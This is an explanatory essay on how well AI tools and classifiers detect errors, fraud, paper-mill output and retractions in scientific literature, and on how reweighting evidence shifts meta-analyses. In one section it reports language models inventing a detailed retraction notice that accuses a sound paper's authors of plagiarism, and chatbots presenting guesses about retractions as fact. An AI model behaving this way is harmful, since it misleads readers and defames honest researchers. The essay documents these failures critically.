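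Tests in which every paper contains an error also don't measure how many false flags a model raises on sound papers. In FLAWS, GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper, of which at most a few belonged to the planted error. The others may have been false alarms or real mistakes already in the paper, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. An editor who used the same instructions on a sound paper might also get a long list.

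The Black Spatula Project set out to learn how many errors language models can detect in papers, how serious they are, and which models and instructions work best. Its volunteers try models on papers they choose or on withdrawn ones, and experts can offer to check the results. YesNoError has checked a large number of papers, but that number doesn't indicate its precision. Measuring precision would require people to verify a random sample of the errors it flags.

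### Asking for a review instead of a list of errors

A model may miss an error because nobody told it to look for one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI systems that write complete reviews. They used a language model to damage the reasoning in each of 133 accepted AI papers in up to three ways, each in a separate copy. One kind of edit overstated a finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Another added a result that no experiment supported. The third weakened a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed from it.

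They also made copies with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling. A system that detected the damaged reasoning should have written more about soundness, become more critical and given lower scores. None of the systems changed its reviews significantly more after the damaging edits than after the harmless ones.

Dycke and Gurevych checked that their method could detect a reaction to a planted flaw. They applied the same statistical test to artificial reviews that mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and found a clear difference. The systems therefore seem not to have reacted to the planted flaws, at least on average.

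The systems used models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Some of the edits may also have been too mild to deserve a harsher review. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they examined made the paper less sound, but they agreed with one another on this only slightly more than expected by chance.

The instructions may also have contributed. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. A general review also has to cover originality, clarity and the choice of experiments, so a flaw in the reasoning is only one of many things the model could comment on.

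Dycke and Gurevych also compared the review of each harmlessly edited paper with the review of the unaltered version. Depending on the system, the two reviews shared 27% to 57% of all their distinct statements. An author could receive substantially different criticism after changing only the spelling or layout.

### Whether the conclusion survives

Deciding how far to trust a paper involves judging how serious its errors are as well as finding them. Bianchi and colleagues counted a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. Their checker and the human judges classified the 263 confirmed mistakes as follows.

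| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

They agreed on 225 mistakes, which gives a kappa of about 0.66. This is far higher than the 0.16 that uncalibrated raters achieved on RoB 2, although the tasks are very different. If the judges saw the checker's marks before deciding, that may also partly explain the agreement.

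The table leaves out the 53 false flags, some of which the checker may also have marked as substantive. The share of "substantive" flags that were right is therefore between 48% (62 of 129), if all the false flags were marked that way, and 82% (62 of 76), if none were. An editor who looks only at the most serious flags would need to know where in that range the true figure lies.

The definition of a substantive mistake is broad, so a count of "papers with substantive mistakes" does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The checker and the judge both called this substantive because it could mislead readers, but it may have had no effect on the experiments. Another paper, on optimal control, used an invalid step in probability theory that undermined three of its four main theoretical results.

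A theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong. In a paper on contrastive learning, a way of training models by comparing examples, the proof used an equals sign where it needed "less than or equal to" and omitted an absolute value. The checker found both errors and proposed corrections, and the theorem still held.

In a paper on graph neural networks, which process data arranged as points and connections, the checker found a step that did not follow in the proof of a theorem. The theorem said that two different graphs would always receive different representations. A human judge then showed that the theorem itself was false, using a counterexample of two graphs with two unconnected points each. The points had the values 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other.

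The judge chose a function that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which the theorem's assumptions allow. The final representation pools the original values with the new ones. The first graph's values change from 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, while the second graph's change from 1 and 3 to 0 and 2. Both graphs therefore end up with the same set of numbers, which contradicts the theorem.

Models can do some of this work themselves, as Google's tool did when it constructed a counterexample in the Banach space paper. They can also propose fixes. For 240 of the confirmed mistakes, the GPT-5 checker proposed 207 fixes, and people accepted 157. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, the figure Bianchi and colleagues report, and 65% of all 240 mistakes. For the other 33 mistakes, the checker returned "No immediate fix", which the researchers suggest may be a sign that a mistake is serious.

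The consequences of an error are often harder to judge in empirical papers, because the text may not contain enough information to work them out. Гоменюк warns that a mistake in an article does not prove that the study itself was fundamentally flawed. In the GPT-5 audit, the text of one robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500, while a table gave 1,000. The checker and the human judge both called the contradiction minor, but neither could tell from the paper which number was right. Someone would have to ask the authors or look at their code.

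## What happens when a detector is run over a whole literature?

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the papers are faulty, but faulty papers are usually much rarer in a whole literature. Because precision falls with the base rate, a detector with good test scores can still produce mostly false flags there.

### Rare faults and false flags

Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 100,000 papers, of which 2% are seriously flawed. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 flawed papers and 4,900 of the 98,000 sound ones. Only 1,800 of its 6,700 flags are correct, a precision of 27%.

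If 15% of the papers are flawed, the same detector makes 13,500 correct flags and 4,250 false ones, and its precision is 76%. The number of false flags hardly changes because most papers are still sound, but there are 7.5 times as many flawed papers to find. For a base rate b, recall r and specificity s:

precision = rb / (rb + (1 − s)(1 − b))

If 2% of papers are faulty, perfect recall would raise the detector's precision only from 27% to 29%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 65%. So when faults are rare, the most important thing to know about a detector is how often it flags sound papers. Developers can measure this rate properly only on papers like those the detector will screen.

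People then have to check the flagged papers. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a non-profit index that vets journals, spent 837 hours on 473 investigations in 2024, or about 1.8 hours each. Checking a paper may take more or less time, but this figure gives a rough idea of the workload.

| | 2% flawed | 15% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 13,500 |
| False flags | 4,900 | 4,250 |
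| Precision | 27% | 76% |
| Hours to check every flag | 11,900 | 31,400 |
| Hours per flawed paper found | 6.6 | 2.3 |

At the lower base rate, the checkers would spend about 8,700 of their 11,900 hours on sound papers. The detector would still save them a lot of work. If they picked papers at random, they would check about 50 papers, which would take almost 90 hours, for each flawed one they found.

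### A quarter of a million cancer papers

In January 2026 the medical journal The BMJ published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, the largest exercise of this kind in cancer research. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise papers from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fabricated or low-quality papers. Paper mills probably work from templates, so the titles and abstracts of their papers may share phrases that the classifier can learn.

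The researchers trained the classifier on text from 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database tags as paper-mill products, and from 2,202 controls that they presumed genuine. The classifier is a version of BERT, a fairly small language model that can learn from labelled examples to sort text. It scores each sentence of a title and abstract and averages the scores.

On 551 papers held back from training, the classifier had an accuracy of 91%, a recall of 87% and a specificity of 96%. The researchers also tried it on 3,094 papers that volunteer investigators had listed for image manipulation, along with 3,100 more controls. Recall was again 87%, and specificity was 99%.

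The detector screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The share flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it passed 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure based on citations.

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the flags are false if 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills, but nobody knows the true share. An earlier estimate for all of biology and medicine was 3%. If that were also true of cancer research, at least 70% of the flags would be false, because the classifier flagged more than three times as many papers as paper mills would have produced. The researchers think paper mills affect cancer research more than other fields, partly because its data are easy to fake.

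The number of flags offers another rough check. With a recall of 87% and a specificity of 96%, the classifier should have flagged about 12% of a literature in which 10% of papers came from paper mills. It flagged 9.87%, which better fits a paper-mill share of 7%, and in that case about 38% of the flags would be false. If specificity is really 99%, as in the second test, the paper-mill share is about 10% and fewer than a tenth of the flags are false. The proportion of false flags therefore depends heavily on a difference of three percentage points in specificity.

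Neither test shows which figure applies to ordinary papers, because the control papers were unusual. To keep undetected fakes out of the control group, the researchers chose papers from four prestigious journals, highly cited papers from Taiwan, and papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions. A genuine but unremarkable paper in a minor journal may resemble paper-mill text much more closely than these do. There is some evidence that false positives are rare, because the classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s. Most of those flags are probably false, since the first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s. But cancer papers have changed since then in topic and style, and the training examples were mostly recent, so the false-positive rate may be different for newer papers.

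### Learning to recognise a country

A large share of the retracted papers in the training data came from Chinese institutions, but only 101 of the 2,202 controls did, and all 101 had appeared in the four prestigious journals. A classifier trained on such data could partly learn to distinguish the prose of an ordinary Chinese laboratory from that of an elite journal. The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers whose first author worked in China, 20% of those from Iran and 2% of those from the United States.

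Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier could be biased against Chinese authors, but they think their tests suggest otherwise. It wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls. Papers from China made up 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of the validation papers overall, so if anything it seems to have been lenient towards Chinese authors.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because half of the validation papers were controls and few of those were Chinese. Since 47% of the whole set came from China, roughly nine in ten of the paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. About 90% of the classifier's misses would therefore also have been Chinese if it missed papers regardless of country. With so few Chinese controls, the 39 false flags are almost no evidence of how often the classifier flags honest Chinese papers.

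The same flag rate could result from very different shares of paper-mill papers. If the classifier wrongly flags 4% of honest Chinese papers, then about 38% of Chinese cancer papers come from paper mills. If it wrongly flags 23%, the share is 20%, and more than half of the flagged Chinese papers are honest. To tell which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to investigate a random sample of ordinary Chinese papers by hand. The paper recommends manually verifying a larger and more diverse set of Chinese publications.

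Some evidence suggests that the classifier detects more than nationality. It flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable cell lines or gene sequences, although it had no information about those errors. This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also reported how many similar papers without such errors the classifier flags.

Detection looks much harder when the controls are more closely matched. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared the full texts of 800 papers retracted for fraud with those of 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics. Five text-based methods classified between 61% and 76% of the papers correctly. The best method caught 77% of the retracted papers but wrongly flagged 26% of the controls. At those rates, if 2% of papers were fraudulent, only about 6% of the papers it flagged would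 be fraudulent. Markowitz considers such methods unfit for identifying new frauds by themselves.

The two results are not directly comparable because Markowitz included every kind of data fraud, and a lone researcher who invents figures uses no template that a machine could recognise. The comparison still suggests that some of the 91% accuracy in the cancer study may have come from differences in journal, country and topic.

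Scancar and colleagues call a flag "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". A flagged paper may come from a paper mill or involve some other misconduct. It may also be honest work that a paper mill copied, or honest work whose authors imitated a paper-mill article, or the model may have made a mistake. The classifier gives no reasons, so readers can't tell from the flag alone which of these applies.

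### Flagging whole journals

Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues built a classifier for journals instead of papers and described it in Science Advances in August 2025. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ's index and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*, the classifier screened 15,191 open-access journals and flagged 1,437. The researchers estimated that 1,092 of the flags were correct and 345 were false, and that the classifier had missed about 1,780 questionable journals.

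These figures give a precision of 76% but a recall of only 38%. Acuña told Beadle in an interview for *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals* that the false positive rate was around 24%, which is the share of flags that were wrong. Statisticians usually use the term for the share of sound journals that were flagged, which was about 3%.

The precision is fairly high because questionable journals were common in the collection, at about 19% by the researchers' estimates. If only 2% of the journals had been questionable, the same recall and specificity would have produced a precision of about 22%. Users can also lower the threshold, which catches more questionable journals but wrongly flags more good ones.

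An editor can check these flags more easily than those from the cancer study. The classifier uses features such as self-citation, the number of articles a journal publishes and whether its editorial board members appear in databases of researchers. It also shows which features led to each flag. Checking 1,437 journals at the DOAJ's pace would take about 2,500 hours. That is three times what its team spent on investigations in 2024, but still possible. Checking 261,245 cancer papers at the same pace would take about 460,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for some 270 people.

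A flag on a journal also affects authors whose own work is sound. Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity investigator who co-wrote the cancer study, told Lius that questionable journals can contain good papers, partly because some researchers cannot afford the fees of mainstream journals (*AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*). Acuña told Beadle that many authors in such journals are from the Global South.

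### Asking a chatbot what has been retracted

Retractions are public record, so determining whether a paper has been retracted ought to be easier than determining whether it is fake. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three openly downloadable models without internet access. The test used the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended.

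| Model | Retracted papers recognised | Answers claiming "clear errors" in published papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) | 80% |

Combining the models would not have helped much. All three missed the same 125 papers, compared with the roughly 98 expected if their answers had been independent. Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, the details it gave were usually wrong.

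Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals in different fields. Given the full texts, the models produced 55 false claims of retraction and 48,977 correct statements that a paper had not been retracted, an error rate of 0.11%. Almost as many other answers were missing or in an unusable format. Given only titles and abstracts, the models produced 28 false claims.

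Some of the false claims came with an invented retraction notice. For one sound mathematics paper, a model produced a notice, attributed to a different journal, that accused the researchers of copying text, equations and figures. It listed the supposed sources, mentioned the COPE guidelines and ended with the editor-in-chief's title. A reader unfamiliar with the paper might well have believed it.

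An error rate of 0.11% is low for a single paper but high relative to the share of papers that journals retract. Suppose one paper in 1,000 is retracted and a model recognises 15% of those. In 100,000 papers, it would correctly report 15 retractions and falsely report about 110. Thelwall reasonably advises readers to ignore such claims.

In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked whether each paper contained "clear errors" in its research methods and told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. They still flagged such errors in most papers (see table). The share flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal. In the humanities journal, GPT OSS flagged errors in 58% of papers and Gemma in 97%. A manual check of 30 papers found only two plausible cases, and the other flags were wrong or concerned minor slips such as a missing decimal point. The GPT-5 audit of AI papers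 had a similarly high flag rate, but most of its flags were correct, so a high flag rate alone doesn't show whether a detector is finding real faults.

Models can also infer a retraction from an author's reputation. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesia researcher, has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

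On average, the chatbots recognised fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly reported a retraction for almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. They may have flagged some of the namesakes' papers merely because of the surname. An author's record is a sensible reason to look more closely at a paper, but the chatbots presented guesses based on that record as fact. When the researchers asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, the answers had changed, and some now said only that a paper was "worth double-checking".

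Newer products that search the web should do better, but being able to search doesn't guarantee it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025, using five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools marketed to researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. For this task, an ordinary program that looks up each reference in a retraction database would be cheaper and more reliable than a language model's memory.

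### When a flag only sets priorities

Those who favour screening can reply that precision matters less than it seems, because a flag only tells people where to look first. In *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals*, Bauchner and Rivara (2026) argue that human review alone can no longer ensure integrity when the biomedical sciences publish more than three million papers a year. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) reports that Acuña wants human professionals to do the final analysis. On the arithmetic alone, the reply is a good one, since even a precision of 27% makes a search more than 13 times as efficient as random checking.

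But the reply holds only if someone checks a flag before it has any effect. Three journals from a large publisher already use the cancer classifier on new submissions in this way, according to Scancar and colleagues. People make every decision, and the journals never reject a manuscript on the classifier's output alone. Nobody has arranged similar checks for the 261,245 published papers, and no journal could easily find the staff for them. Others can request the list of flagged papers, but the researchers have not posted it publicly, which at least protects individual authors from the kind of exposure the statcheck reports caused.

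The overall figure, however, spread without its qualifications. The Queensland University of Technology, where one of the researchers works, announced that the tool had identified more than 250,000 papers that "may have been produced" by paper mills (QUT, 2026). A photo caption in *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* (Mathur, 2026) changed this to nearly one in ten papers "flagged as fake", and EMJ ran the headline *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake*. Based on the researchers' estimate of false flags, the classifier had correctly flagged about 7% of the papers.

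The people who check flags also need evidence that does not come from the detector. The cancer classifier flags papers without giving reasons, and an editor who rereads the abstract sees only the text that produced the flag. The editor has to examine the images, ask for the raw data or verify the cell lines. If there is no time for that, it is easiest to trust the score. Clarivate's editors at least apply separate criteria to the journals that its AI-supported tools pick out.

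Setting priorities can be unfair even when every final decision is correct. If honest papers from one country attract more false flags, their authors wait longer and answer more questions. The results of the checks can then make the detector more biased. Suppose two countries each produce 500 fraudulent papers, and the detector finds 400 from one and 100 from the other. Editors confirm all 500 and add them to the training data, as Scancar and colleagues propose doing with newly confirmed paper-mill papers. The next version then learns from four times as many frauds from the first country. Checking a random sample of unflagged papers from every country would reveal this imbalance and show how many bad papers the detector misses, which matters because people may treat an unflagged paper as having passed a test.

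After a check confirms a problem in a paper, the journal still has to act on it. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers that Byrne and colleagues identified remained uncorrected. People had already found the faults in these papers, so a better detector would not have helped get them corrected.

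## What happens when findings are reweighted and not retracted?

Reweighting can change the conclusion drawn from a body of evidence while every paper in it stays in good standing. Journals act slowly on bad papers, if they act at all, so reviewers and software developers may prefer to give a doubtful study less weight. This can change the conclusion as much as a retraction would, and readers are less likely to notice it.

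### Two equally precise trials

Meta-analysts pool results by taking a weighted average. In the simplest method, the weight of each study is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so a study with half the standard error counts four times as much. For two studies with effects y₁ and y₂ and weights w₁ and w₂:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose one trial finds an effect of 0.40 and another finds 0.00, each with a standard error of 0.10. Each has a weight of 100, and the pooled effect is 0.20. A quality score usually multiplies this weight. If a rater scores the first trial 0.9 and the second 0.3, their weights become 90 and 30, and the pooled effect is 0.30. Reversing the scores makes the pooled effect 0.10.

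| Quality scores | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

With one set of scores the treatment clearly works, and with the other it may do nothing, although nobody has collected new data or found an error. (The intervals assume that both trials estimate the same underlying effect.)

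Weighting by precision is mathematically justified because it gives the pooled estimate with the smallest random error. Anyone can recalculate the weights from the published standard errors. A quality score of 0.3 has no such basis. It doesn't mean that the trial's result is 30% true or that its bias has a particular size.

A low score also does not remove bias. If the treatment does nothing and poor blinding produced the whole effect of 0.40, scoring the poorly blinded trial 0.3 and the sound one 0.9 still leaves a pooled effect of 0.10. If the poor blinding caused no bias, the same scores discard most of the evidence from a good trial.

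### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues showed how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of quality scale. They took a set of trials comparing low-molecular-weight heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with standard heparin. They sorted the trials into high and low quality using each of 25 scales.

With six of the scales for rating trial quality, low-molecular-weight heparin was not significantly better than standard heparin in the high-quality trials and looked better only in the low-quality ones. With the scale most favourable to it, the high-quality trials showed a clear advantage, with a relative risk of deep vein thrombosis of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90). A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have recommended the drug or not, depending on the scale.

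Total scores were not significantly related to the size of the effect, but one component was. Trials in which outcome assessors knew which drug each patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, with an interval of 1% to 57%. A total score can hide this flaw because a trial that loses points for it can regain them on items that have little to do with bias.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, who developed one of the 25 scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that the comparison had used a version of their list published in 1991, which they had since changed. This is a fair defence of their current list, but someone still has to decide how many points each item in any new version deserves.

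Jüni and colleagues advised reviewers to assess the relevant aspects of each trial separately and explore how each one influences the results. Similarly, a GRADE rater who finds a high risk of bias lowers the certainty of the evidence but does not change the estimate. For the two trials above, a reader would see the estimate of 0.20 with a lower certainty rating, and ideally also the result without the flawed trial.

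Intermediate weights can still be justified. Reviewers who reject quality scores are also choosing weights, because they give each trial either full weight by including it or zero by leaving it out. A better-founded method is to estimate how far bias might have moved a trial's result and include that uncertainty in the standard error. Suppose a rater thinks bias could typically have shifted the first trial's result by about 0.20 in either direction. The square of its standard error rises from 0.01 to 0.05, its weight falls from 100 to 20, and the pooled effect becomes 0.07.

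A critic can dispute the figure of 0.20 because it is a claim about the size of a bias, though evidence for it is hard to find. An AI judge could apply such adjustments to thousands of reviews, but it would need the same evidence.

### Leaving bad trials in

When a journal retracts a trial, researchers can measure how much the trial mattered by recalculating the meta-analyses that included it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled them. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, then reran each one without the retracted trials.

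| What changed after removal | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages are adjusted for overlap, since many of the meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review. About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction of effect and their statistical significance. Those with few trials were the most likely to change. In one comparison of two drugs for nausea after surgery, only three of 19 trials remained, and the relative risk fell from 1.36 to 0.94.

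The researchers also found 157 guidelines that drew on 68 reviews with substantially altered results. This figure probably overstates the harm to patients, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. The guideline that cited the review of nausea drugs, for example, did not use the affected comparison. But the search left out guidelines in other languages and those that relied directly on a retracted trial rather than citing a review.

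It is also unclear how much of the change was due to bad data. Journals had retracted some of the trials for reasons unrelated to their data, and removing those trials had nearly the same effect. The direction changed in 8.0% of the meta-analyses that had included them, compared with 8.5% for trials retracted over their data, and significance changed in 16.0%, compared with 15.7%. Some of the change may come from removing any trial, especially from a small meta-analysis. Removing randomly chosen sound trials would show how much.

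Earlier estimates of how much retracted papers affect meta-analyses vary widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study in which removing retracted papers from 229 meta-analyses made no significant difference, and another in which it changed the results of more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

Reducing the weight of a fabricated trial is a poor substitute for removing it. Suppose a meta-analysis pools one fabricated trial with an effect of 0.60 and five genuine trials, each with an effect of 0.20, and all are equally precise. The pooled effect is 0.27 with the fabricated trial at full weight, 0.24 at half weight and 0.20 without it, so halving the weight leaves more than half of the distortion.

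But removal usually has to wait for the journal to retract the paper. In the VITALITY study, the median retraction came 21 months after publication, and a quarter took more than seven years. Temporarily reducing a trial's weight could protect readers in the meantime, but only if the detector that picks the trials is precise. At the 27% precision of the example detector in the previous section, nearly three in four of the studies marked down would be sound.

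### Predicting which findings will replicate

Weights could also come from predictions of whether a finding would replicate, that is, whether researchers who repeated the study with new data would get a similar result. Replications are expensive, so several teams have trained models to predict their outcomes from published papers.

The best-known model comes from *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). It was trained on the main texts of 388 psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. A program turned the words into numbers, based partly on how often each word appears in a paper and how rare it is elsewhere. The model learned which patterns in these numbers went with successful replications, and it classified 68% of the papers correctly.

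Wu and colleagues then used the model to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*, Uzzi reports a higher accuracy, about 75%, on another set of replicated studies. Uzzi says this matched a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcomes of replications, "at a small fraction of the cost".

Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and colleagues objected to the model in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of them also set out the argument in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argued that the training set was tiny and that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields. They also argued that the model relied on superficial features of the text, which may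 have nothing to do with whether a study is sound.

A model can predict replication fairly well without assessing any study. Suppose that 30% of findings replicate in one field and 60% in another, and that the model can recognise only the field. If it predicts failure for every paper in the first field and success for every paper in the second, it will be right 65% of the time when the two fields are equally common. Anyone who used its predictions as weights would give less weight to every paper in the first field, including the most careful.

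Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model and found some support for the worry about style. The model's predictions correlated with 75 of 220 language features, such as the number of nouns, when chance alone would produce about 11. Only five of these correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of features tested. The training data also contained 37 duplicate entries, but these do not explain the original result, because an improved model trained without them was 70% accurate.

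The model had probably also learned something about the papers' substance. Wu and colleagues had removed p-values and sample sizes from the text, yet the predictions still correlated with both. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found the same when they rebuilt the model. A correlation with style doesn't show whether the model was judging style or substance, because longer papers may report more experiments.

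### People and machines in the SCORE programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a much larger test called SCORE, which covered papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

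Two teams collected human forecasts, which were right 76% and 78% of the time on each team's best measure. Three other teams built automated systems, including a prediction market with bots as traders, but none was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems learned to predict the judgments of human experts. The systems matched the overall distribution of those judgments modestly well but could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

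The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that helped run SCORE, has since held a public competition in which teams used automated methods of any kind, including language models, to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a team that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

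| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims rated highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team in the first round would have done better by always answering 50%. In the second round, the models' predictions clearly carried some information about which claims would replicate. Both rounds used claims from SCORE, and the teams had received the first round's outcomes as training data before the second.

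Performance fell in the third round, which used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. Crockett and colleagues would expect this of models that learn the habits of particular fields. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives another possible reason: fewer findings replicated (46%) than in the earlier rounds, so the models may have been too optimistic. With only 41 claims, chance may also have contributed.

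Even the better predictions would be risky to use as weights. In the third round, 29% of the lowest-rated claims replicated, and 39% of the highest-rated claims did not. The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before they call automated prediction viable, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The predictions could already help a funder choose which studies to repeat first, because the new replication would expose a wrong prediction.

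Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on replications, applied thirteen definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A model trained on one definition may therefore give low scores to findings that count as replicated under another.

A statistical predictor is simpler than a prediction market and may work as well. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared the two on 70 replicated studies. The predictor's probabilities matched the actual replication rates, while the markets' probabilities were too high.

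### Which studies an AI search tool cites

Quality scores and replication forecasts are numbers that someone chose to calculate, but an AI search tool may weight studies without any explicit score. When it answers a question with ten citations, it gives weight to those ten studies and none to the rest.

Which articles an AI tool finds depends partly on which ones it can open. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier search by people had found 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. After one of the researchers logged in through a university library, the two tools that could use the login increased their totals from 42 to 82 articles and from 15 to 79.

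The barriers had little to do with the quality of the research. Without the login, one tool found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, even though articles in these journals are free to read after a year. In some fields most papers are behind a paywall. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports that more than 80% of papers are open access in astronomy but fewer than 10% in pharmacy.

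Together, the five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. If they missed trials in the same pattern, the omissions would act much like a quality score. Suppose half of the trials are recent, with an average effect of 0.40, and half are older, with an average of 0.00. The average across all the trials would be 0.20, but the average across the trials the tools found would be about 0.25.

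AI search can also find studies that human reviewers miss. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* tested Elicit, an AI research tool, on four reviews. Elicit found only 24% to 67% of the studies the reviewers had included, but it also found some eligible studies they had missed.

The order of search results also affects which evidence an agent reads. An agent that first reads a supportive study may search for more like it and stop before it reaches the contrary evidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using two language models and 200 questions from medical reviews. For each question, they kept the set of studies fixed and put either the supporting or the opposing ones first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average direction of the evidence the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders. Real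 search engines rarely sort results by conclusion this way, so the usual effect is probably smaller. But checking the citations would not reveal the effect, because each one could be accurate.

Language models also cite some papers more often than chance would predict. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 real papers and let them cite at most ten. Each paper had its real title and abstract but false author names and a false date, with no journal or citation count. The tenth of the papers cited most often in the experiment received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with about 16% if the models had chosen at random.

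The models largely favoured the same papers. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration, so asking several AI tools is a weak safeguard. Eight human experts who did some of the same tasks showed no such shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. The experiment covered one topic in machine learning, and it can't show whether the favoured papers were better or just read more like papers that people cite.

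Models appear to favour reputable work when they can draw on reputation. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models asked to write reference lists preferred highly cited and recent papers, prestigious journals and short titles.

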